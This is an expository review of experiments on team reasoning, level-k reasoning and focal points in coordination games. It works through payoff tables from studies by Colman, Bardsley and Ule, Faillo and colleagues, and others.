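Colman and colleagues wrote the public-cause stories to encourage people to think as a team, and the stories may have had that effect. But the stories also differ in other ways. People may care more about a best friend than about a neighbour. Money for charity ends up in the same collecting tin, so someone who pictures the scene will want the largest total even without thinking of the two collectors as a team. The experimenters explained that the stories were only meant to make the payoffs easier to understand and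 that the players themselves would receive the cash. The size of the difference suggests that the stories influenced many participants anyway.

Sugden (2008), in *Nash equilibrium, team reasoning and cognitive hierarchy theory*, objects that these games are "decomposable", meaning that the amount a player's option adds to the pair's total doesn't depend on what the partner does. In the charity story, the highest-total option always adds £11 and the self-regarding option always adds £10. A player with a prosocial orientation, meaning an individual preference for high joint earnings, can therefore find the best option by adding two numbers, without thinking about the partner's choice. A team reasoner will choose the same option, so choices in these stories don't distinguish the two kinds of player and are no better evidence of team reasoning than choices in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

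### Five games without a story

In the abstract games, the value of a choice to the pair depends on what the partner does. For each game, participants read nine sentences, each stating how much each person would get from one combination of choices. The instructions reminded them to consider what the other person was likely to choose. Game 1 has the following payoffs in pounds, with the row player's first.

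| Game 1 | Column player picks C | Column player picks D | Column player picks E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row player picks C | 8, 8 | 5, 9 | 5, 5 |
| Row player picks D | 9, 5 | 7, 7 | 5, 9 |
| Row player picks E | 5, 5 | 9, 5 | 6, 6 |

The pair does best if both choose C, which pays them £16 in total. But a player who expects the other to choose C can get £9 by choosing D. A player who expects D can get £9 by choosing E, and a player who expects E can do no better than choose E too. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to choose E, which pays them £6 each.

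A selfish player has no reason to choose C in this game, whatever they believe about their partner. D pays more than C if the partner chooses C or D. If the partner chooses E, C and D pay the same, and E pays more than both. So an unusual guess about the partner can't justify choosing C here, although it could in some of the other games.

The other four games have different payoffs, but in all of them C is best for the pair and E is the only equilibrium choice. Krueger (2008), in *Methodological individualism in experimental games*, points out that E is dominant only in Game 5 and complains that "the deck is stacked against game theory". In the other games, a selfish player can't settle on E without thinking about what the partner will do. It would not be very surprising if people failed to reach an equilibrium that takes several steps to find, but their preference for C needs more explaining.

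| Game | C (best for the pair) | D | E (equilibrium) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 32% | 15% |
| 2 | 57% | 4% | 40% |
| 3 | 56% | 40% | 5% |
| 4 | 86% | 6% | 7% |
| 5 | 54% | 0% | 46% |

In every game, more than half of the participants chose C. Colman and colleagues compared C with E and found a clear difference in Games 1, 3 and 4, but C's lead in Games 2 and 5 could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.14 and 0.51). The comparison with E overstates C's lead in Games 1 and 3, where more participants chose D than E. Compared with D, C's lead is borderline in Game 1 (*p* is about 0.05) and not significant in Game 3 (about 0.17). C's share of the choices is still interesting without a significant lead, because standard theory predicts that nobody will choose C. Even in Game 1, where C was least popular, 43 of the 81 participants chose it.

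Choosing C also earned less on average, against a partner drawn at random from the participants, than the most profitable option in every game, by between £0.51 (Game 3) and £1.46 (Game 5). Typical earnings were between £6 and £9.

Games 2 and 5 are closer to the prisoner's dilemma than they look. Almost nobody chose D in either game, and without D both are the same prisoner's dilemma. Two people who choose C get £8 each, and two who choose E get £7 each. If one chooses C and the other E, the one who chose E gets £9 and the other gets £5. Cooperation rates of 57 and 54 percent are unremarkable for such a game. Game 1 is more informative because people used all three options and a selfish player has no reason to choose C.

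After each decision, participants said what they expected their partner to choose. Between 76 and 88 percent of those who chose C in the abstract games expected their partner to choose it too. Each of these people could have earned £1 more by switching to D in Games 1 and 3 or to E in Games 2, 4 and 5. These people made up between 42 and 47 percent of all participants in Games 1, 2, 3 and 5, and about 70 percent in Game 4.

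Colman and colleagues conclude that these players must have deliberately rejected individual payoff maximization. That is probably true of many of them, but some may have seen that both would get £8 if both chose C and stopped reading before they noticed the £9. Nobody tested whether the players had found the more profitable reply.

The stories may also have influenced choices in the abstract games, which always came second. Colman and colleagues doubt this because the tasks looked so different and two of the four stories encouraged self-interest. Their defence is reasonable, but giving half of the participants the abstract games first would have settled the question.

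### Adding up the rows

People who didn't choose C may have been using level-1 reasoning. A level-1 player assumes that the partner is equally likely to choose each of the three actions, and so picks the option whose three possible payoffs have the largest sum. The table shows these payoffs and their sums for the row player, with the payoffs in order of the partner's choice (C, D, E).

| Game | Choosing C | Choosing D | Choosing E | Level-1 choice |
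|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 + 5 + 5 = 18 | 9 + 7 + 5 = 21 | 5 + 9 + 6 = 20 | D |
| 2 | 8 + 7 + 5 = 20 | 7 + 6 + 6 = 19 | 9 + 5 + 7 = 21 | E |
| 3 | 9 + 7 + 7 = 23 | 10 + 7 + 6 = 23 | 5 + 9 + 8 = 22 | C or D |
| 4 | 8 + 9 + 5 = 22 | 6 + 7 + 5 = 18 | 9 + 5 + 6 = 20 | C |
| 5 | 8 + 5 + 5 = 18 | 5 + 6 + 6 = 17 | 9 + 7 + 7 = 23 | E |

In Games 1, 2, 3 and 5, the most common choice after C was a level-1 choice. Participants chose something other than C 146 times in these games, and 127 of those choices fit level 1. In Game 4, C is both the level-1 choice and the best choice for the pair, and C's share of choices was far higher than in any other game.

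Participants seem to have chosen E when it looked good on average, and few seem to have worked out that it was the equilibrium. In Games 2 and 5, where E has the largest sum, 40 and 46 percent chose it, compared with between 5 and 15 percent in the other three games.

The people who chose the runner-up in Games 1, 2, 3 and 5 may instead have expected their partner to choose C and taken advantage, since the runner-up is also the most profitable reply to C. Game 4 can distinguish this explanation from level-1 reasoning because the most profitable reply to C is E, which pays £9 instead of £8, while C has the largest sum. If a third of the participants had been looking for cooperators to exploit, many should have chosen E, but only six people did.

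Sugden concludes that the most credible explanation is that some participants were team reasoners and others behaved as cognitive hierarchy theory predicts. A rough calculation supports this. In Game 1, 53 percent made the team-reasoning choice and 32 percent made the level-1 choice. If the same people reasoned the same way in Game 4, where both types choose C, about 85 percent should have chosen C, and 86 percent did.

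Game 3 fits less well. C and D have the same sum there, so level-1 players should have split evenly between them. All the team reasoners and half the level-1 players, roughly 70 to 75 percent of the total, would then have chosen C. Instead, 56 percent chose C and 40 percent chose D, as if nearly all the level-1 players had picked D. Perhaps they were drawn by the £10 available only from D, but that is a guess made after seeing the result.

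Level-k reasoning can't explain the C choices on its own. C has the smallest sum of payoffs in Game 1, and no player at level 1 or above would choose it. Level-0 players choose at random, so they would sometimes choose C, but they would choose every other option equally often, and none of the 81 participants chose D in Game 5. People also weren't just choosing the option with the largest possible payoff. In every game except Game 4, C's highest payoff was £1 less than another option's.

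Colman and colleagues explain the variation between games differently. Choosing C together paid the pair £4 more in total than the equilibrium in Games 1 and 4, but only £2 more in the others. In Game 3, E was the only option that could leave a player with the lowest payoff, £5. In Games 2 and 5, E was the safer choice. These differences may have mattered, but the size of the joint gain is not a convincing explanation by itself, because Game 1 had one of the two largest gains and the smallest share of C choices. The gain might explain why so few people chose E in that game, but not why a third chose D, whereas level-1 reasoning explains both.

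The games' complexity may have led some participants to think this way. In *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017) suspect that games of this size were too demanding for people, since so many seemed to choose at random or assume that their partner would. Widespread random choice is unlikely, because almost no one chose D in Games 2 and 5. But a person faced with nine sentences about money might well just compare averages, even if they would think harder about their partner in a simpler game. The proportion of level-1 players here is therefore a poor guide to how people reason in a two-by-two game.

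### Would a concern for the partner explain it as well?

The evidence for the mixture depends on counting everyone who chose C as a team reasoner unless they could have been at level 1. Van Lange (2008) disputes this in *Collective rationality*. Van Lange accepts that people often ask what "we" want, but argues that an existing model of social value orientation (how a person weighs their own outcomes against other people's) explains the results just as well. In this model, people care to different degrees about their own payoff, the other person's payoff and equality between the two.

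It isn't hard to construct such a person. Suppose a player adds both people's payoffs together, adds 2 if they are equal, subtracts 2 if they are not, and expects the partner to choose at random. In Game 1, C's three possible outcomes have joint payoffs of 16, 14 and 10, which sum to 40. The two players' payoffs are equal in two of these outcomes and unequal in one, so the adjustment raises the sum to 42. D's sum falls from 42 to 40 because two of its three outcomes are unequal, and E's rises from 36 to 38. The player therefore chooses C, and the same rule leads to C in the other four games.

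If a little over half of the participants were like this and most of the others were selfish level-1 players, the results would look much the same, with Game 4 again having the highest share of C choices. Nobody in this population would reason as a team or need to think about what the partner will do. Sugden's mixture makes different assumptions about the people who choose C, but both mixtures fit the choices.

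In their reply, *Team reasoning and collective rationality*, Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008) concede that some participants seem to have ignored what their partner was likely to do. They maintain that many others used team reasoning, and that transformed payoffs can explain the results only if players never reason strategically, which they consider unrealistic. They also suggest adding team reasoning to the list of social value orientations. Colman, Pulford and Lawrence (2014) state the objection more precisely in *Explaining Strategic Coordination*, where they describe Van Lange's approach as level-1 reasoning applied to payoffs that already include a taste for equality.

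The assumption that the partner chooses at random is less unrealistic than the reply implies. Most of the people who didn't choose C seem to have made it, and level-1 reasoning tended to predominate in the 2014 experiments. But the people who did choose C seem not to have ignored their partner. When stating what they expected the partner to choose, they named C between 76 and 88 percent of the time, which they shouldn't have done if they believed the partner was choosing at random.

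Game 4 makes these expectations harder to interpret. Of the people who chose C there, 81 percent expected their partner to choose it too, about the same share as in the other games. The share should have been lower if about a third of them were level-1 players who thought all three options equally likely. Perhaps level-1 players simply compare average payoffs without forming a view about others. When asked afterwards what their partner would do, they may have named their own choice. Krueger similarly suggests that people expect others to choose as they do.

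The expectations don't rule out social preferences either. Someone who cares about the partner and expects them to choose C has a good reason to choose C. In Game 1, switching to D would gain the player £1 and cost the partner £3, so even moderate concern for the partner would prevent it. Such a player is thinking strategically and is not a team reasoner. The reply is right that concern for the partner doesn't by itself explain why people expect C, but wrong if it implies that a strategic player with that concern wouldn't choose C.

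In some games, however, the player would need a reason for that expectation. Suppose that both players in Game 3 care only about their joint earnings, and both know this. If one player expects the other to choose C, the best reply is C, which earns the pair £18. If one expects the other to choose E, the best reply is E, which earns them £16, compared with £12 for C and £15 for D. Both choosing C and both choosing E are now equilibria, so the players, like the hunters in a Stag Hunt, still need a reason to expect the better one.

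## Do people coordinate by asking what is best for the group?

In some games, both players always receive the same amount of money, so neither generosity nor a dislike of inequality can determine what they choose. They only have to coordinate, and researchers can use their choices to study how people find the group's best outcome when they can't talk.

Hi-Lo is the simplest of these games. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2008) reports experiments in which more than 96 percent of players coordinated on Hi. Few other experiments have used the game, but *Testing team reasoning* (2022) also describes the choice of Hi as virtually universal.

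This is weak evidence about how people reason, because level-k reasoning also leads to Hi. The same is true of games with more options, as long as one prize is larger than all the others. With prizes of 10, 9 and 8, for example, the options are worth an average of 3.33, 3 and 2.67 against a partner who chooses at random, so a level-1 player chooses the 10, and so does a team reasoner.

In *A critique of team and Stackelberg reasoning*, Gintis (2003) argues that economists can do without team reasoning because the principle of insufficient reason serves the same purpose and applies to more games. Under this principle, someone with no grounds for thinking one possibility likelier than another should treat them all as equally likely. A player who has no idea what the partner will do therefore treats each of the partner's options as equally likely and picks the best reply.

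As Colman and colleagues showed, perfectly rational players can't justify choosing Hi in this way, but real people may well stop reasoning after one step. Players using the principle respond to a partner who is assumed to choose at random, as in level-k reasoning, and no one has to think about the group.

### When every match pays the same

In a pure coordination game, every match pays the same amount, so the prizes give no reason to prefer one option over another. In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York without having arranged a place. The most common answer was Grand Central Station. Players can coordinate on an option like this, called a focal point, because it stands out to all of them. In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) confirmed in controlled experiments with real money that people match far more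 often than they would by choosing at random.

People may choose whatever catches their eye. In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis suggested that players coordinate through such inclinations. A shopper facing dozens of similar toothpastes might take the one in the brightest packaging, and someone trying to match that shopper would take it too. This gives another version of level-k reasoning, in which level-0 players choose what stands out to them instead of choosing at random, and higher-level players anticipate this.

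One can test this version by asking some people to choose freely and others to coordinate. In an experiment by Mehta and colleagues, people trying to name the same number as a partner tended to say 1. This was not the most common answer among people who could name any number they liked, so the coordinators were not just repeating the most popular free choice. They may have been looking for a rule that would lead both players to the same number, such as "take the smallest", although their answers alone can't confirm this.

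Bardsley and colleagues also asked people to guess what others would find salient. The most common guesses differed from the most common choices in the matching coordination games, though they should have been the same if coordinators were only trying to anticipate each other's inclinations. But in many of the games in both studies, people coordinated on what they would have chosen anyway, so salience seems to explain part of the evidence. It is also the only one of these explanations that makes any prediction for a game like heads or tails, where neither team reasoning nor replying to a random partner favours either side.

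### Three tens and a nine

Team reasoning and level-k reasoning can predict different choices when several options share the largest prize. Schelling described a game in which two players each choose one of four options. If they choose the same one, each gets 10 for any of the first three options or 9 for the fourth. If they choose different options, they get nothing. Bardsley and colleagues used games of this kind in which people could tell the options apart only by their prizes, so nobody could aim for "the first 10" and expect their partner to know which one that was.

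A player whose partner chooses at random has a one-in-four chance of matching, whatever the player picks. A 10 is therefore worth 2.5 on average and the 9 is worth 2.25, so a level-1 player picks one of the 10s. A level-2 player expects this and also picks a 10, as do players at all higher levels.

If both players aim for a 10, they have a one-in-three chance of picking the same one by luck, so each can expect 3.33. If both choose the 9, each gets 9 for certain. Karpus and Gold point out that aiming for a 10 would be better only for a pair that loved risk enough to prefer a one-in-three chance of 10 to a sure 9.

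The theories predict different choices for any odd prize between 3.33 and 10, so the odd prize doesn't have to be almost as large as the others. A pair maximising its average payoff should choose the odd option whenever it pays more than 3.33, but a player who expects their partner to choose at random should choose it only if it pays more than 10.

Choosing the 9 takes some foresight. Both players would be better off matching on any of the 10s than on the 9, so the 9 is best for the group only when they take into account the chance of failing to match. People who ask what is best for the pair but overlook this risk will pick a 10, as a level-1 player would.

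People aren't always drawn to the largest number. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, cite the 9 as the most common choice in the game with three 10s. In two similar experiments by Bardsley and colleagues, choices in the number games fitted team reasoning in Amsterdam but tended to favour level-k reasoning in Nottingham.

The participants had also chosen among words or phrases. These tasks encouraged people to look for the odd one out in Amsterdam, but left more room for picking favourites in Nottingham. Bardsley and colleagues suggest that these habits carried over to the number games, where the 9 is the odd one out and a 10 is the natural favourite. They also considered answers to a questionnaire, and conclude that people's reasoning depends on the context of the decision.

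Spillover would explain the conflict, but it would weaken the evidence both for and against team reasoning. Someone in Amsterdam who had got used to looking for odd ones out could have chosen the 9 without asking what was best for the pair. Spillover is also only a guess made after the fact. The experiments took place in different countries, so the people differed as well as the tasks. A proper test would give both sets of tasks to people from the same population.

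Van Elten and Penczynski (2019), in *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, provide some more direct evidence about reasoning. They gave players an incentive to explain their decisions to other members of their own group. The explanations indicated that team reasoning was important when payoffs were equal, whereas level-k reasoning often led to coordination failures when payoffs were unequal.

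### The same choice under two descriptions

Even a clear majority for the 9 would not have shown that players ask what is best for the group, because the prediction that level-k players choose a 10 assumes that they see four options. They may see only two, "the 9" and "one of the 10s".

Bacharach built variable frame theory, a theory of focal points, on this idea. A player's frame is the set of attributes that come to mind, and the player treats things as a single option if those attributes don't distinguish them. Players choose rationally among the options as they see them. *The Variable Frame Theory of Focal Points* (Bacharach and Bernasconi, 1997) tested the theory and confirmed most of its claims. Bacharach and Stahl (1997) combined these frames with level-k reasoning.

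Suppose a level-1 player sees only the two options and expects the partner to choose between them with equal chances. Choosing the 9 is then worth half of 9, or 4.5. Choosing one of the 10s pays only if the partner also chooses a 10 and picks the same one, so it is worth 10 × 1/2 × 1/3, or about 1.67. This player chooses the 9, just as a team reasoner would.

The same problem affects games with labels. When people had to coordinate on one of Ford, Ferrari, Porsche and Jaguar, they most often chose Ford. Bardsley and colleagues took this as evidence of team reasoning, because a pair that divides the list into one ordinary brand and three luxury brands can be sure to match by choosing the ordinary one. But a level-1 player who divides the list in the same way will also choose Ford. Bardsley and Ule describe two other experiments, in which people had to pick the same segment of a disc and shading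 made one segment unique. One research team interpreted the choice of that segment as level-k reasoning with frames, and another interpreted essentially the same behaviour as team reasoning.

Choosing 10 is no more decisive than choosing 9, since a team reasoner who overlooked the risk of a mismatch could also choose 10. So either choice fits either theory unless we know how people describe the options to themselves. Daskalova and Vriend (2021), in *Learning frames*, modelled people who learn from experience which descriptions work, and the model fitted existing coordination data well. But someone who plays only once has no results to learn from and must use whatever description comes to mind.

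### A game with losses

Gintis proposed a game that distinguishes the theories more clearly. Two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 10. If they choose the same number, each wins that many units of money. If they choose different numbers, each loses the larger number. If one chooses 3 and the other chooses 7, for instance, both lose 7.

All ten matches are equilibria, and matching on 10 is best for both players, so a team reasoner chooses 10. But 10 is also the riskiest choice, because a player who chooses it loses 10 if the partner chooses any other number. The table shows a player's expected payoff from each number if the partner chooses at random.

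| Number chosen | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff | −5.3 | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.3 | −5.5 | −5.8 | −6.2 | −6.7 | −7.3 | −8.0 |

For example, suppose a player chooses 3 and the partner is equally likely to choose any number from 1 to 10. If the partner also chooses 3, the player wins 3. If the partner chooses 1 or 2, the player loses 3, and if the partner chooses a higher number, the player loses that number. The ten results add up to 3 − 6 − 49 = −52, an average loss of 5.2. For any number *n*, the expected loss is (*n*² − 5*n* + 110)/20.

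The best replies to a random partner are therefore 2 and 3, and the worst is 10. A level-2 player who thinks the partner is equally likely to choose 2 or 3 should choose 3, which breaks even, while 2 loses half a unit on average. People who dislike risk or are especially sensitive to losses should prefer 2. Choosing 1 is always a mistake against a random partner, because 2 has the same chance of winning and the same possible losses, but a prize of 2 instead of 1.

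Gintis expected team reasoning to fail completely in this game. Bardsley and Ule found no evidence that anyone had tested his prediction, so they ran the experiment with 44 people at the University of Amsterdam. Everyone started with €15, divided into 30 units, enough to cover the largest possible loss in all three rounds.

In one condition, both members of a pair chose freely. In the other, one member chose freely, knowing that a computer was choosing at random for their partner. The partner still won or lost money, so a player's choice affected two people in both conditions. Every participant made their own choice in both conditions. Half started with the game in which both members chose, and no one learned any results until the end.

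When both people chose freely, 64 percent chose 10, compared with 14 percent when the partner's number was random. Between the two conditions, 68 percent of participants changed their number. Few people chose 2 or 3 in either condition, 7 percent when the partner chose freely and 11 percent when the partner's number was random. These results are strong evidence that most people weren't treating a human partner as if that person chose at random.

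People responded poorly to a partner who really did choose at random. The most common choice was 1, and many others were near the middle of the range. Some people in the free game might therefore have been trying to reply to a random partner without finding the right number. But adding everyone who chose 1 to those who chose 2 or 3 raises the total in that game only to 16 percent. Only 18 percent of people chose the same number, other than 10, for both kinds of partner.

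Choosing 10 doesn't require much confidence in the partner. If a player thinks the partner will either choose 10 or pick at random from the other nine numbers, 10 is the best choice as long as the chance of the partner choosing 10 is above about 21 percent. Given how people actually chose, picking 10 would have won about 2.6 units on average against another participant, while every other number would have lost money. A selfish player who predicted other people's behaviour correctly would therefore have chosen 10 too. The experiment shows that people don't assume others choose at random, but it doesn't show how they form their predictions.

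### Could a new description rescue level-k reasoning?

Players in Gintis's game could still lump options together, though they don't have to, since every number has a different prize. Suppose a level-1 player sees only "10" and "some other number", and expects the partner to choose each with equal probability. This player would also choose 10, because it breaks even on average, while any other number loses more than 7 units on average if a partner who avoids 10 picks at random from the remaining nine.

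However, this description is much harder to justify than "one of the 10s" was in the earlier game. There, players couldn't tell the three 10s apart, so they had to treat them as a group. Here they can distinguish all ten numbers. Other than its place at the end of the list, the obvious reason to single out 10 is that it gives both players the largest prize. Someone who starts by looking for that outcome has already taken the first step of team reasoning. The objection is still possible in this game, but it is a good deal less convincing.

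Bardsley and Ule's second experiment rules out another explanation, that people choose 10 just because it is a prominent number. It had three versions, each with different participants, which kept the numbers and the losses the same but changed the prizes.

- In the easiest version, a match on a prime number paid that number and any other match paid half of it. The best number was 7.
- In the middle version, a match on 8!/7! paid its full value and any other match paid half. The best number was 8, since 8! is eight times 7!.
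- In the hardest version, a match on the number *x* for which 9<sup>*x*</sup> = 59,049 paid its full value and any other match paid 4. The best number was 5.

A player who worked out the arithmetic might worry that their partner hadn't, and choose a low number to limit the loss. Bardsley and Ule expected this worry to make level-k reasoning more common in the harder versions.

Each participant played first with another person and then with a computer that was sure to choose the number with the highest joint prize. They knew how the computer would choose, but they had to find the number themselves.

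| Version | Players | Best number | Chose it with a person | Chose it with the computer | Chose a best reply to a random partner, with a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 30 | 7 | 47% | 57% | 7% |
| Middle | 28 | 8 | 50% | 43% | 4% |
| Hardest | 32 | 5 | 50% | 47% | 25% |

Of the 90 participants, 44 chose the best number with another person, and 44 chose it with the computer. Many of those who missed it with a person may therefore have been unable to find it, rather than unwilling to choose it. Of those who chose it with the computer, 83 percent had already done so with a person. Bardsley and Ule had predicted that people who doubted their partner would choose a low number with a person and then the best number with the computer, but only 7 percent of all participants did this. Some of them may have worked out the answer only after the first game, so their choices may not reflect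 doubt.

The last column of the table probably understates the number of cautious players. The best replies to a random partner were 2 or 3 in the easiest version, only 2 in the middle version, and 1 or 2 in the hardest. If people who chose 1 in the first two versions were also trying to protect themselves, the shares there rise to 13 and 29 percent, and the share then does not clearly increase from the middle version to the hardest.

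The way people changed their choices is better evidence of caution. Of the 35 participants who chose different numbers with the person and the computer, 26 chose the lower number with the person. The share who did so rose from 63 percent in the easiest version to 75 percent in the middle version and 82 percent in the hardest. A few people may well have protected themselves against a partner who couldn't do the sums.

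But some of the shift towards lower numbers may have come from high guesses with the computer, rather than from level-k reasoning. A player who knows that the computer will choose 8, 9 or 10, but not which, is bound to lose by choosing a low number, so a high guess can make sense when the computer is certain to find the answer. With the computer, 32 people chose a number above the correct one, compared with 18 with another person.

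### Other ways to reach the best outcome

Bardsley and Ule also considered quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people make mistakes. Players choose more profitable options more often, but don't always choose the most profitable one, and they allow for the same kind of error in others. If people err as much as an earlier experiment on a different game suggested, the model predicts that in all four games they will choose each of 1, 2 and 3 more often than any higher number.

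With much less error, the model also has an equilibrium in which people choose the group's best number about 87 percent of the time, but it still has another in which they favour low numbers. Players therefore need a reason to expect one rather than the other. Team reasoning is meant to explain how people settle on an outcome, while the model describes what happens once they have.

About a third of the participants in the first experiment and half of those in the second didn't choose the number that team reasoning predicts. The best number in the first experiment, 10, was obvious, so poor arithmetic can't explain why a third of the participants didn't choose it. Some of them may have feared the possible loss, but they didn't settle on the numbers that would best limit it. A mixture of team reasoners and level-k players explained most of the choices in Colman and colleagues' abstract games,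 but it doesn't fit these remaining choices well.

The risky games also can't distinguish team reasoning from Stackelberg reasoning, the other theory that Gintis criticised. A Stackelberg reasoner chooses the action that would give them the highest payoff if their partner could foresee it and make the best reply. In Gintis's game, a partner who foresaw 10 would choose 10, so the player chooses 10 without needing to think of the pair as a team. In the game with three 10s and a 9, a player who followed the same rule literally would choose a 10, because the imagined partner would foresee which one. Choosing the 9 therefore counts against Stackelberg reasoning, unless players recognise that no real partner could tell the 10s apart.

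## What happens when the players want different outcomes?

In Hi-Lo, the players want the same outcome and only have to coordinate on it. But often people agree that they need to coordinate and disagree about how. Two friends may want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the cinema and the other a concert. Game theorists call this the Battle of the Sexes. Here is a version with small amounts of money.

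| Battle of the Sexes | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| X | $5, $6 | 0, 0 |
| Y | 0, 0 | $6, $5 |

Either match pays the pair $11. The players fail to match if both hold out for the $6 or if both try to give it to the other. They need something other than the payoffs, such as a label that stands out, to choose which match to aim for. Schelling expected even the player who gets the smaller payoff to follow a good label. This makes sense for the row player, who gets $5 if both follow a label that points to X. If both choose at random, they match only half the time, and the row player can expect $2.75.

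### A label that stops working

Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich tested this idea in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008). Their web appendix gives the instructions. In one game, players imagined going to either the Sears Tower, a famous Chicago skyscraper, or the AT&T Building across the street. In the equal version, each player would get $100 if they met at either building. In the unequal version, one player would get $100 and the other $110 if they met at the Sears Tower, and the amounts would be reversed if they met at the AT&T Building. In a similar game, players chose between the labels X and Y for a chance to win $5 or $6 in real money.

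With equal payoffs, the labels led players to coordinate often. With slightly unequal payoffs, players coordinated no more often than if they had chosen at random, according to Faillo and colleagues. When the difference was small, they tended to choose the outcome that favoured the other player, which researchers call the "after you" effect.

Level-k reasoning can explain both results if level-0 players go for their own highest payoff and use the label only to break ties. When payoffs are equal, level-0 players follow the label, and higher-level players make the same choice to match them. In the unequal game above, the level-0 row player chooses Y and the level-0 column player chooses X. At level 1, each player tries to match the other's expected choice, so the row player chooses X and the column player chooses Y. At level 2, they switch back. Two players at the same level therefore never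 match, and the label has no effect at any level.

Team reasoning doesn't explain the failure so easily. Faillo and colleagues argue that anyone who can use a label to coordinate when payoffs are equal should be able to use it when payoffs differ slightly. A defender of team reasoning could reply that people stop seeing themselves as a team when their interests conflict. Bacharach's theory allows this because it holds that group identification depends on the situation, but the theory then needs to predict which conflicts have this effect.

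Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich also used games in which players tried to mark the same slice of a pie. Two slices were the same colour and the third was different. The table gives the two players' payoffs, the share of people who chose the odd-coloured slice, and a pair's expected total from each approach.

| Two slices of the same colour | Odd-coloured slice | Chose odd slice | Pair's total if both choose it | Pair's expected total if both pick one of the others at random |
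|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6, $5 and $5, $6 | $5, $5 | 90% | $10 | $5.50 |
| $10, $5 and $5, $10 | $5, $5 | 83% | $10 | $7.50 |
| $6, $5 and $5, $6 | $7, $5 | 29% | $12 | $5.50 |
| $6, $7 and $7, $6 | $7, $5 | 7% | $12 | $6.50 |

The odd slice is best for the pair in all four games because the players can be sure of matching on it. In the first and third games, the other two slices are identical. The odd slice pays one player $2 more in the third game and the other player no less, yet the share of players choosing it fell from 90 to 29 percent, which is lower than if they had chosen at random.

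In the two games where the odd slice was popular, it was also the only slice that paid both players the same amount. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2022), in *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, point out that people may choose payoffs because they like equality or efficiency, but few are likely to pick a label because they like it. By that reasoning, the pie games can't show whether the colour or the equal payoffs attracted people. An experiment by Zoë Bett and co-authors, which Faillo and colleagues cite, suggests that colour isn't needed. Players chose between payoffs of 6 and 7, 7 and 6, or an equal amount each, without distinctive labels. Everyone chose the equal option when it paid 6.5 or 6 each, and 78 percent chose it when it paid 5.

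### Eighteen variations on three options

Faillo and colleagues studied the effect of payoffs more systematically. They had 126 students at the University of Trento play 18 games, redrew partners before each game, and showed no results until the end. Every game offered three circles of the same colour, and players earned money only if both chose the same circle. Two of the circles had identical or mirror-image payoffs, such as €10 for one player and €9 for the other on one circle, and the reverse on the second. The third circle was always the group-optimal choice, because players who aimed for one of the other two had no good way to agree on which.

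The share who chose the third circle ranged from 1.6 to 97.6 percent. (The paper's text gives a maximum of 96.8 percent, but its full results include the higher figure.) The table shows ten of the games.

| First two options | Third option | Chose third option |
|---|---|---|
| €10, €9 and €9, €10 | €8, €7 | 1.6% |
| €10, €9 and €9, €10 | €8, €8 | 43.7% |
| €10, €9 and €9, €10 | €9, €8 | 5.6% |
| €10, €9 and €9, €10 | €9, €9 | 69.0% |
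| €10, €9 and €9, €10 | €10, €10 | 97.6% |
| €10, €10 and €10, €10 | €9, €9 | 13.5% |
| €10, €10 and €10, €10 | €11, €9 | 17.5% |
| €11, €10 and €10, €11 | €12, €9 | 19.8% |
| €12, €9 and €9, €12 | €11, €10 | 69.0% |
| €11, €9 and €9, €11 | €10, €10 | 88.9% |

If players had chosen at random, the third option would have received a one-third share. Team reasoning predicts a larger share in every game, and was right in 11 of the 18. Level-k reasoning predicts a larger share in some games and a smaller share in others, and was right in 12. But in seven games both theories correctly predicted a larger share, so those games don't help to choose between them. In the nine games where the theories made different predictions, team reasoning was right four times and level-k reasoning five times.

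Both theories were wrong about the remaining two games, in which the third option paid €11 and €9 or €12 and €9. In each, the third option divided the money less equally than the other two. The game with the €12 and €9 option can be compared directly with the one in which the third option paid €11 and €10. Every match in both games pays €21 in total, so the size of the joint prize can't explain any difference between them. When the third option was the most equal of the three, 69.0 percent chose it, compared with only 19.8 percent when it was the least equal. Level-k reasoning predicts the opposite, because the €12 should attract level-1 players who stand to receive it.

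Making the third option's payoffs exactly equal usually had a large effect. When they changed from €9 and €8 to €9 each, the option's share rose from 5.6 to 69.0 percent. The change also added €1 to the joint prize, but that is probably too little to explain the shift. When the other two options paid both players €10, the same change raised the third option's share only from 11.9 to 13.5 percent. Equal payoffs therefore seem to help most when no other option has them.

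Dai, Zheng and Zizzo (2023), in *Theories of reasoning and focal point play with a matched non-student sample*, found a similar pattern among 42 students in Beijing. Equal payoffs raised the third option's share from 7 to 48 percent when the other options were unequal, but only from 19 to 26 percent when those options were equal.

People also tended to avoid the third option when it was worse for both players than either alternative. Only 13.5 percent chose €9 each over two chances at €10 each, which is much less favourable to team reasoning than the results of the Amsterdam games with several 10s and a 9. Some of the others might have hoped to match on one of the €10 circles by its position on the screen. To do as well as a sure €9 each, they would have needed to match 90 percent of the time, which requires about 95 percent of them to favour the same circle. In the layout with the strongest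 preference, only 63 percent of the choices between the first two circles went to the more popular one, so the chance of matching was 53 percent.

These players may not have been using level-k reasoning, since team reasoners who overlook the risk of a mismatch would also choose a €10 circle. Faillo and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of such naive team reasoners and more sophisticated ones could explain the main patterns in their results. The sophisticated ones might also avoid the €9 option if they expected their partners to be naive. But this mixture wouldn't explain why a small conflict of interest stopped people from using the Sears Tower as a meeting place.

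Level-k reasoning combined with a dislike of inequality is unlikely to explain why players chose the equal outcome. In the game where the third option gave each player €9 and the other two gave one player €10 and the other €9, such a player would have to prefer €9 to €10 even though the partner gets €9 either way. Few people would give up a euro just to avoid being ahead. It is more plausible that players saw the equal outcome as one they could both find. They may have chosen it because they were looking for the best outcome for the pair, or simply because they expected others to choose it.

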